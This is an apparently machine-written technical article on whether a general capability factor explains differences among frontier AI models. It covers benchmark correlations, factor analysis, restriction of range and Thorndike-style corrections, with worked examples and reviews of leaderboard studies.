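# Restriction of range and whether a general capability factor separates frontier AI models of similar scale

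## What a general capability factor is and why the range of models matters

A general capability factor, or general factor, is a single unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the scores of many AI models on many tests. They can infer it because a model that does well on one kind of test, such as mathematics, usually does well on others, such as coding. Psychologists developed the idea to study human intelligence, and it describes AI models well when the sample includes both weak and strong ones. It is much less clear whether it also describes the differences among frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. These models might differ in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task by taking actions, because some have more of one general ability or because each is good at different things.

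On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a large public leaderboard, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on both of its main indices, with 53 points each for general intelligence and 62 each for coding agents. Their results on individual tests differed. Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Five days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. The equal totals could mean that the models have the same general ability but different specific strengths, or they could be an accident of which tests went into the average.

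### Scores, correlations and one shared factor

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. On most older benchmarks, the model only answers questions. On an agentic benchmark, it works through a multi-step task by acting in an environment, for example with a terminal, a browser or other tools. To do this, it needs a scaffold, which is software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results. An agentic score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Astra scores 59% on Terminal-Bench in the general index of Artificial Analysis and 56% in the coding index, where it runs inside OpenAI's Codex software.

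The correlation between two benchmarks run on the same set of models measures how closely the models' standings on one match their standings on the other. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, a model's standing on one benchmark determines its standing on the other. At 0, its standing on one doesn't help predict its standing on the other, and below 0, models that score high on one tend to score low on the other. Because the correlation is calculated across models, it can change when the set of models changes, even if the benchmarks stay the same.

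In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared how music pupils at a boys' preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two tones apart. Pupils who ranked high in one tended to rank high in the others, with every correlation between 0.40 and 0.83. He concluded that all these activities draw, to different degrees, on one common function, and that the rest of each activity is specific to it.

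That conclusion fits in one line:

score = loading × general ability + specific part

General ability is one number per model and stays the same on every benchmark. The loading is one number per benchmark, the same for every model, and measures how strongly the score depends on general ability. The specific part is what general ability does not explain in a model's score on a benchmark. It includes both real ability particular to that benchmark and measurement error, which the equation alone cannot separate.

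If all quantities are standardized, so that zero is the average of the models in the set and one unit is a standard deviation, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and general ability. Its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that general ability explains. Spearman put the loading for music at 0.70, so the common function accounted for 49% of the differences in music and something else for the other 51%. The equation can also be tested against data. If the specific parts of two benchmarks are uncorrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. When a cluster of benchmarks correlates more than this, the analyst needs a group factor, which is a narrower quantity common to some tests but not all. An agentic factor, if one exists, would be an example.

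### Components and factors

Two methods are commonly used to estimate the shared quantity, and writers often treat their results as interchangeable. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the standardized scores that varies most from model to model. The first-component share is the percentage of total variance that this sum captures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines the general factor of AI models this way. Factor analysis instead fits the equation above, modeling only the variance that benchmarks have in common and setting the specific parts aside.

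Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, prefers factor analysis because a principal component mixes shared variance with variance unique to each test. Even if twelve benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would account for at least one twelfth of their total variance, because it is the weighted sum that varies most. The two methods also report percentages of different totals. On a leaderboard snapshot with twelve benchmarks, Zhu found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of total variance, while the first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of common variance. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, it would have accounted for 100% of common variance by construction. Comparing such figures therefore requires knowing what each is a percentage of.

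Neither method identifies a cause. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor, a statistical regularity, from the stronger idea that a single capacity makes the scores correlate. For AI models, the regularity could come from a common mechanism, from overlapping training data, or from later models being better at nearly everything. Any of these could produce a factor that explains a large share of the variance in scores.

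### Six invented models

The table below uses made-up numbers to illustrate the effect of the range of models. Each score is the model's general ability plus a specific part of +4, 0 or −4 points. The specific parts in each row add up to zero, so a model's average over the three tests equals its general ability.

| Model | General ability (and average) | Knowledge exam | Coding test | Agentic test |
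|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 44 | 36 |
| C | 60 | 56 | 60 | 64 |
| D | 80 | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 84 | 76 |
| F | 80 | 76 | 80 | 84 |

The tests rank the six models in much the same order. Every test places A, B and C in the bottom three, in the same order. Each pair of tests correlates at 0.97, and the first component captures 98% of the variance. From these figures, the tests appear to measure one thing.

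If we include only D, E and F, the tests no longer rank the models similarly. The knowledge exam ranks them D, E, F; the coding test E, F, D; and the agentic test F, D, E. Each pair of tests now correlates at −0.5, and the first-component share drops to 50%, the lowest possible with three models.

Yet the models at the top are no more uneven than those at the bottom. Model A scores 4 points above its average on the knowledge exam and 4 below it on the coding test, exactly as D does. The 40-point gap in general ability between A and C is much larger than that unevenness. D, E and F have the same general ability, so their scores differ only because of the unevenness. Real leading models rarely tie exactly, but the example uses a tie to keep the arithmetic simple.

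### Two claims about one factor

People who argue over whether AI has a general factor often mean different things. Some mean that a single factor describes models from weakest to strongest, while others mean that it explains the gaps among the leading models. In the table, the first claim is true and the second is false, even though the tests and equation are the same.

The general factor's share of variance is the variance in scores due to general ability divided by the total variance. Adding a few weak models to the sample increases the variance due to general ability, and removing them reduces it. Different samples can therefore give different shares without contradiction, and a reported share is interpretable only if the models are specified.

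Good evidence supports a general capability factor across the whole range of models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. But this is weak evidence about the leading models. Krakauer points out that pooling models from different periods inflates correlations, since later models are better at everything. Zhu limits the conclusions to the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Even in that sample, release date accounts for about half of the variance in the dominant factor, so a sample from a frontier leaderboard can still span a wide range of ability.

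Testing the claim about the leaders requires a set of models close in training compute, release date or overall ability. Zhu notes that a ranking of models released months apart largely reflects the trend of progress, whereas a buyer usually chooses among models on sale at the same time. Someone who studies only D, E and F and finds no common factor can't conclude that general ability is an illusion. That would be the same mistake, in reverse, as reading the 98% as a fact about those three models.

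### Why a factor can fade among the leaders

Spearman had to explain why the general factor did not show up in a select group. At Columbia University, Clark Wissler had found that mental tests correlated with students' grades at only 0.06 on average, and with one another at 0.09. Spearman replied that university students are selected for ability and so differ less in intellect, which lowers every correlation. He blamed the testing more, because students took 22 tests in 45 minutes, three students at a time, while the observers also took notes on their hair and noses. In a footnote about course grades, he added that each student concentrates on the subjects that serve his purpose, which links subjects for reasons unrelated to natural ability. The same three explanations apply to frontier models: a narrow range, noisy scores and a change in how abilities relate to one another.

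The models in the table differ little in general ability, so specific abilities account for a larger share of the remaining differences in their scores. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range, and its size depends on how much the spread of general ability has shrunk. It can occur without any change in the models' abilities.

A changed structure means that abilities have become less closely related among the top models, for instance because developers now train for different kinds of work. If D, E and F were uneven by 12 points each while A, B and C were uneven by 4, a narrow range would no longer fully explain the weaker general factor. Krakauer favours this kind of explanation. On four benchmarks, the first-component share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models specialized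 in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. A smaller spread of general ability would also have lowered the share.

Newer results are similarly ambiguous. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in eleven domains. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9%, though they judged Astra bad at software engineering. This weakness may mean that Astra is a specialist, but it may equally be ordinary unevenness that is noticeable only because its rivals are so close overall.

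Noisy scores can produce disagreement where no real difference exists. If two leading models are truly 2 points apart and each score has an error of 3 points, either could easily come out ahead on any one test. Published scores do change by such amounts. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, on 4 September 2026 and 31% on 9 September. Over the same five days, Fable 5.1 went from leading the general index alone to sharing first place.

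Some errors are systematic, so averaging repeated runs does not remove them. Kan and colleagues report that safety classifiers, filters that block risky requests, sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, lowering their total scores. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks first in biology, probably because its competitors refuse more often. That gap matters to a user with a biology task, but it is poor evidence of which model has more biology knowledge.

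### What the answer changes for a user of one index

Many people judge models by a composite index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. How useful such a number is for judging an agent depends on which explanation holds.

When the range is narrow, the index is still a reliable measure of the gap between a leader and a much weaker model, but it gives little help in choosing between leaders. In the table, D, E and F all have an index of 80, but F is the best choice for a buyer who needs agentic work because it has the highest agentic score of the three.

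A changed structure is a more serious problem for the index because equal totals would hide large differences in what agents can do. A reviewer who relied on the total could miss a model that is exceptionally strong in one risky domain. Separate scores for groups of related tasks would fix this, and Epoch AI already publishes versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics.

If the leaders' differences on single tests are mostly error, the advice is nearly the reverse of that for a narrow range. A buyer who picks F for its agentic score is then relying mostly on chance, and the average over many tests is a better guide because random errors partly cancel. Whether to trust the total or a single test therefore depends on whether the part of a score specific to that test is mainly ability or mainly error.

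A high rank on an index also doesn't show that an agent is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

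## What studies of weak and strong models together find

Since 2023, most studies that looked for a general factor in samples ranging from small, weak models to the best of their day have found a large one. Their estimates range from about two thirds to nine tenths of the variance in scores, and these are the baseline for any claim that the factor fades among frontier models. The studies used different models, tests and methods, and differences in statistical method alone explain some of the disagreement between their estimates.

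### One factor on the open leaderboards

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. He started with 60 tests, nearly all of them multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. He kept a test only if at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, which left 22. Scores on these tests had an average correlation of 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of their total variance. One factor also accounted for 85% of the variance on GLUE, a leaderboard with 88 models and ten tests of language understanding.

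Ilić then checked whether the factor depended on his choice of tests. He drew two non-overlapping sets of ten tests, extracted a factor from each, and correlated the models' scores on the two factors. The correlation averaged 0.99 over 100 repetitions, but the pool of tests was narrow, since 57 of the original 60 are subject papers from a single exam, MMLU. TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a loading of only 0.57, so the factor explained about a third of its variance.

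Three rules for counting factors indicated one factor, but parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those that random data of the same shape would produce, indicated two. Ilić kept one because the two candidates correlated at 0.8 and the second mostly reflected TruthfulQA scores.

A year later, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac produced a more careful version, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Many models on such leaderboards are slight variations on one another, so they are not independent cases. Ilić and Gignac therefore began with 3,862 models and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Less strict filtering, which left samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, and the average correlation between them was 0.73.

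In this sample the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 85% in the earlier paper. Part of the difference comes from how the two analyses divided up the variance that the tests share. A single factor fitted the new data poorly, so Ilić and Gignac added a group factor for the knowledge and reading tests and let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors implied. Both additions absorb variance that a one-factor analysis would have attributed to the general factor, so the lower figure does not mean that models became less alike.

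In human samples, a general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. Ilić and Gignac offer several reasons why theirs explained more. Their tests were long, often with hundreds of questions, and models do not get tired, so the scores contained little random error. They also concede that their tests were less varied than a good human test battery. Another likely reason is that the leaderboards included both models that could only guess and models that got most answers right, a range of ability that human studies rarely cover.

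### What model size explains

The general factor rises with model size, as it should if it mainly separates weak models from strong ones. Ilić found a correlation of 0.48 between the factor and a model's number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Ilić and Gignac found 0.54. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the factor that a straight-line relationship with size explains, which is only 23% and 29%. In the 2024 sample, though, ability climbed steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that, so the relationship is not really a straight line.

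Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, gives a more orderly picture as long as the comparison stays within one family of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced the scores on standard benchmarks to a few principal components. Within a family, where a developer applies much the same recipe at several sizes, the components follow a simple rule:

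component score = slope × log(training compute) + constant

Scores on these components rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so two models trained with equal compute can have different scores. Even so, a sample that spans many tenfold increases in compute will show large differences in scores.

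But a wide range of sizes does not guarantee a single factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, well below the leaderboard figures. Three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word in ordinary text), together explained 82% of the variance. All three rose with the logarithm of model size, with correlations of 0.70, 0.51 and 0.49 respectively.

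Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modeling. If one kind of training raises one ability and lowers another, a single general factor cannot represent both effects. The leaderboard studies had no tests of pure next-word prediction, so they could not have found this split.

Still, this is weak evidence for three abilities. The analysis had almost as many tasks as models, and it fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, for which Ilić and Gignac set a minimum of 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis found much the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models. Two OpenAI models scored above 3 on the reasoning factor and the next best scored 1.04, so the factor largely reflects the gap between those two models and the other 27.

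### Newer tests, including agentic ones

None of these early studies included the kind of agentic benchmark now used to compare frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, including two agentic ones, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench. In τ-bench, a model uses software tools while dealing with a simulated customer. Parallel analysis kept only one factor this time, which accounts for 75% of the variance.

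Loadings on the general factor run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two agentic tests, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, have loadings of 0.83 and 0.82, so the general factor explains 70% and 67% of their variance. MMLU-Pro, an ordinary knowledge exam, falls between them at 0.825. Across a broad sample, agentic scores therefore depend on the general factor about as much as exam scores do. The loadings also imply a correlation of 0.68 between the two agentic tests. An observed correlation well above that would point to a group factor.

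A general factor depends on which tests are included, and some tests may be unrelated to it. The same paper reports results for ten recent models on a set of puzzles adapted from neuropsychology. The combined puzzle score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on the visual pattern puzzles in the set correlated with that average at only 0.09. Both estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten models, which also span a narrower range of capability than the 156.

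### Filling in the missing scores

The analyses so far need a table with few or no gaps, and that forces researchers to drop most benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, kept the gaps. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including many agentic ones, as of May 2026. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%, contained a score. They then asked how well a few numbers per model can predict the rest. Their method, BenchPress, is a form of matrix completion and works like this:

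1. Convert each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)). This is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so it spreads out scores near the top and bottom, where percentages bunch together.
2. Standardize each benchmark, so that its known scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Make a first guess for every cell: the model's average plus the benchmark's average, minus the overall average.
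4. Give each model two numbers (a₁ and a₂) and each benchmark two numbers (b₁ and b₂), and correct the first guess by adding a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. To find these numbers, hold the benchmarks' numbers fixed and choose the models' numbers that best fit the known scores, then hold the models' numbers fixed and do the same for the benchmarks, and keep alternating. A penalty on large values stops the method from fitting noise where scores are scarce.
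5. Repeat from several random starting points, average the results, and reverse the first two steps to get back to a percentage.

If a model's average is 0.8 and the other two averages are zero, the first guess is 0.8. If the model's two numbers are 0.5 and −0.3 and the benchmark's are 0.4 and 1.0, the correction is (0.5 × 0.4) + (−0.3 × 1.0) = −0.1, and the prediction is 0.7. This corresponds to a score of 67% on a benchmark where the typical model gets 50% and one standard deviation is one unit on the converted scale.

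Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors after a separate test with a simpler method. That method fills the gaps in the table with guesses, approximates the whole table with a chosen number of components, replaces the guesses with values from the approximation, and repeats. They hid known scores, varied the number of components, and measured the prediction error. The error was lowest with two components and rose with more. Two also worked best in a harder version of the test that predicted newer models' scores from older models. BenchPress itself is slightly more flexible because it gives each model its own average as well as the two numbers in the correction.

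A component can always explain some variance in the data used to compute it, but it improves predictions of hidden scores only if the pattern also holds for those scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report variance shares for small blocks of the table that have no missing scores. The first component captured 90.4% of the variance in a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, and 89.6% in a block of six models and 13 benchmarks. I give less weight to these shares than to the predictions.

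Six models can differ in at most five independent directions, so a high share of the variance is easy to reach. The scores in each block are also not standardized, so benchmarks with a wide spread of scores count for more.

The first component looks like the general factor of the earlier studies. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest on it, while models with a billion parameters score lowest. The second component has long-context and coding tests at one end and agentic search and competition mathematics at the other, and it does not rank models by strength. Date may play some part in it, since two of the five most extreme benchmarks at the search and mathematics end are mathematics contests from 2026.

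Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them with a typical error of 4.6 points. When they used only five benchmarks as input, chosen to suit this table, the typical error on the rest was 3.93 points. The five, none of them agentic, were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the Codeforces programming contests and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. An error of 4 or 5 points is excellent for placing a model between the weakest and the strongest, but too large for separating the leaders. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.9 points on the professional tasks of GDPx.

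In their review of earlier work, they mistakenly credit Ilić and Gignac with a factor that explains 85% of the variance across 591 models. The 85% figure comes from Ilić's 2023 sample.

### One number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

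C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because C and D are on the same scale, researchers can compare two models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

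The scale is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, it places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two example benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model at 150 should score σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI distinguishes models near that level much better.

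Ho and colleagues assume a single factor in the equation rather than testing for one. They acknowledge that a single number cannot describe a model completely, and a separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second component on which Claude models stand out. To check how well one number reproduces the scores, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

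Predicting a result from outside the index is a tougher test of the capability score. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The tasks are mostly software work that the model must carry out itself, so they test agentic ability. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

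Across models that differ widely in capability, a general index predicts agentic performance better than most single tests do. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a gap that corresponds to a hundredfold difference in time horizon on their fitted line. The ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a twofold difference on the same line. The line can therefore fit well across the full range and still be little help in predicting differences among the best models.

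### How far apart the models were

The other samples are just as broad. Where sizes are known, the largest model has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Study | Models | Span of the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 1 million to 180 billion parameters | One factor, 85% of variance |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.41 to 530 billion parameters | Three factors, 82% together |
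| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | About 0.1 to 238 billion parameters | General factor, 65.6%, and one group factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | Models scored by Artificial Analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 1 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, where disclosed | Two factors predict hidden scores best |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | Models from several years, up to late 2025 | One number assumed; R² of 0.85 with time horizons |

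Parameter counts are only a rough guide to the spread of ability, and release dates matter as well, as Zhu's results showed.

Epoch AI has measured agreement between benchmarks with rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. It kept benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. Benchmarks of different types agree almost as well as benchmarks of the same type, which is good evidence for a general factor. Epoch AI cites the agreement between benchmarks as a reason for building a single index.

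It also warns that these correlations depend heavily on which models took the tests. Benchmarks that cover many years of releases tend to correlate more strongly with one another, because almost any test ranks models released years apart in the same order. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may well disagree about how to rank models released so close together.

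## How a narrow range of ability weakens a factor

If a single general factor underlies all the benchmark scores, the one-factor equation shows how much a narrow range of ability weakens their correlations.

### How far the correlations fall

Suppose twelve benchmarks all depend equally on general ability. In a wide sample of models, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, so their variance, the standard deviation squared, is 400. General ability contributes 320 of this, and the part specific to each benchmark contributes the other 80. Any two benchmarks share only the 320, so their correlation is 320/400, or 0.80.

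Suppose the sample includes only models whose general ability varies half as much. The spread ratio u (the standard deviation of general ability in the narrow sample divided by that in the wide one) is then 0.5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the contribution of general ability falls to 320 × 0.25 = 80. The specific parts still contribute 80, because models of similar general ability need not have similar particular strengths. The correlation therefore falls to 80/160, or 0.50.

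If L is the squared loading in the wide sample (here 0.8), the correlation r between two benchmarks in the narrow sample is

r = Lu² / (Lu² + 1 − L)

When twelve benchmarks all correlate at r, the first-component share is (1 + 11r)/12. The table applies both formulas to the example.

| Spread ratio u | Variance from general ability | Variance from specific part | Correlation | First-component share |
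|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 320 | 80 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 157 | 80 | 0.66 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 0.50 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 29 | 80 | 0.26 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 80 | 0.04 | 12% |

At u = 0.3, general ability explains about a quarter of the variance in each benchmark, down from four fifths. The correlation falls less for benchmarks that depend more on general ability. At u = 0.3, it is still 0.63 with L = 0.95, but only 0.08 with L = 0.5.

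The same calculation works for unequal loadings. For Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, the implied correlation of 0.68 in the sample of 156 models falls to 0.35 at u = 0.5 and to 0.16 at u = 0.3. A correlation of 0.35 between these tests among leading models would therefore not yet be a reason to think that agentic abilities had become less closely related.

The formula can also be used to check whether a narrower range could explain a reported decline, because narrowing the range multiplies the ratio of general to specific variance by u². Krakauer's first-component share fell from 92% to 64% on four benchmarks. If the four correlate equally, those shares correspond to average correlations of 0.89 and 0.52, and the ratio of general to specific variance fell from about 8.4 to 1.1. A spread ratio (u) of 0.36 would produce the whole decline with no change in structure. This calculation does not show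 whether the later models were that close in ability.

A weak factor can still be measured well. At u = 0.3, the average of the twelve benchmarks would still correlate at 0.90 with general ability in the narrow sample, because the specific parts mostly cancel out. An index could therefore rank the leading models by general ability quite well but predict poorly how they differ on any one benchmark.

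### What stays the same

In the example, a model that is one wide-sample standard deviation higher in general ability scores 17.9 points higher on each benchmark. This difference is the unstandardized loading, and both it and the specific variance of 80 are the same in the narrow sample as in the wide one. The factor's structure is therefore unchanged, although the factor has less variance to explain in the narrow sample.

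The standardized loading falls from 0.89 to 0.71 at u = 0.5 and to 0.51 at u = 0.3, because it measures ability and scores in units of each sample's own spread. When two factor analyses are compared, smaller standardized loadings among the leading models can therefore look like a weaker connection between ability and scores when they may only reflect a narrower range.

*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates the difference with 5,000 simulated pairs of test scores and job performance ratings. The correlation was 0.60 in the full sample and 0.398 among the half with the highest test scores, but the slope of the line that best predicts performance from test scores was the same in both.

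Karl Pearson published formulas in 1903 for how selecting on one variable changes the correlations among others. He derived them for normally distributed data but later wrote that they were "true far beyond the range of the Gaussian distribution" (quoted in Aitken, 1936, *A further note on multivariate selection*). In 1943 Derrick Lawley extended the formulas to selection on many variables at once. His version requires that the other variables depend linearly on the selection variables and that their scatter around that line be the same everywhere.

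Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, applied Lawley's theorem to factor analysis. If a factor model holds in a parent population, one set of unstandardized loadings fits every group selected from it, provided that selection does not act directly on the observed scores and leaves some variation in every factor. The invented models D, E and F do not meet the second condition. They tie exactly on general ability, so their scores contain no information about how strongly each test depends on it.

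The first requirement matters more in practice. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the covariance between scores in a selected group. (A covariance is a correlation before standardizing.) For one factor and two tests i and j, it is

covariance = λᵢλⱼφ + λᵢγⱼ + λⱼγᵢ + ωᵢⱼ

The λs are the unstandardized loadings, and φ is the variance of general ability in the group. Each γ is the covariance between general ability and one test's specific part, and ω is the covariance between the two specific parts. If the selection of models is unrelated to their specific parts, γ and ω stay at zero and only φ shrinks, as in the table above. Meredith proves that selecting on any function of the scores themselves, such as a composite index, breaks this condition.

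### Correcting for the narrow range

Since the effect has a formula, it's tempting to reverse it and report what the correlation would have been without the restriction. The most common method is Robert Thorndike's, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives as

R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow sample, and R is the estimate for the wide one. S and s are the standard deviations, in the wide and narrow samples, of the variable that determined which models were selected. In the example with u = 0.5, each benchmark correlates at 0.71 with general ability, and S/s is 2. The formula gives 0.89, which equals the wide-sample loading.

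The formula is correct only if selection acted directly on one of the two correlated variables (Le and Schmidt, 2006). When a sample is selected on general ability, the formula underestimates the correlation between two benchmarks. In the example, each benchmark's standard deviation falls from 20 points to 12.6. Applying the formula to the correlation of 0.50, with one benchmark treated as the selection variable, would give 0.67 instead of 0.80. Dunbar and Linn found a similar underestimate in a simulation where a third variable determined selection. Using the test as a stand-in for that variable raised the correlation from 0.414 to only 0.540, while a three-variable formula that used the actual selection variable gave 0.590, close to the true 0.60.

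With AI models, the analyst rarely knows the variable that determined selection. A set of frontier models depends on which models developers release, which ones leaderboard operators choose to run, and which ones a researcher drops because scores are missing. Some methods allow for an unobserved selection variable, but *Revisiting Case IV* criticizes one of them for relying on the untestable assumption that this variable has no connection with performance beyond what the observed test captures.

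The other two assumptions, linearity and equal scatter, are also doubtful. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so their relationship with ability must flatten near the top. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a small gain in capability raises a score only about a fifth as much at 95% as at 50%. Scatter also shrinks near the top. If the leaders all score between 93% and 97%, their specific parts can't have the standard deviation of 8.9 points used in the example.

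Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, measured the correction's error in such conditions. They took test scores from 913 schoolchildren, built six data sets that violated the assumptions about linearity or scatter, and selected the best pupils in five different ways. When they kept 90% of the pupils and did not select on one test alone, the corrected correlation was off by at most 14%. When they kept 70%, errors reached 37%. Frontier models usually make up much less than 70% of all models.

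Even so, the corrected value was more accurate than the uncorrected one in five of the six data sets. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes this as the usual result in the literature. In the sixth data set, performance rose more and more steeply with the test score while the scatter shrank, and the correction overshot so much that the uncorrected value was nearly always more accurate. Gross and Fleischman explain that the formula is exact when the slope divided by the scatter is the same in both groups, and overshoots when that ratio is higher in the selected group.

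Their results suggest that whether the correction is too small or too large for AI models will depend on the benchmark. On an old benchmark where the leading models all score near the maximum, the slope flattens, which tends to make the correction too small, as happened in the two data sets with that shape. The correction could easily be too large on a new benchmark where weak models all score near zero, because the slope is steeper among the leading models.

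Small samples also make the corrected correlation imprecise. If a benchmark correlates at 0.5 with general ability among ten leading models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86. At u = 0.3, the correction raises the correlation to 0.89 but adds no information about the ten models, and the interval widens to between −0.54 and 0.98.

### Which question a corrected correlation answers

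Thorndike's correction is for cases where people care about the wide sample. A medical school, for example, uses its entrance exam to choose among all applicants but has grades only for the students it admitted. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge such an exam by how well it ranks the admitted students. The correction estimates how well the exam would have predicted grades if everyone had been admitted.

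Whether general ability separates the leading models is a question about a selected group, like the admitted students. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.26 among the leading models, 0.26 is the relevant figure, apart from estimation error. The corrected figure of 0.80 estimates the correlation across all models, for which the pooled studies already provide direct evidence. It would be wrong to report it as proof that the benchmarks agree among the leading models. Dunbar and Linn note that the correction puts back variance that a partial correlation would take out. A researcher who removes the effects of scale and date and then corrects for restricted range may therefore be partly reversing the first step.

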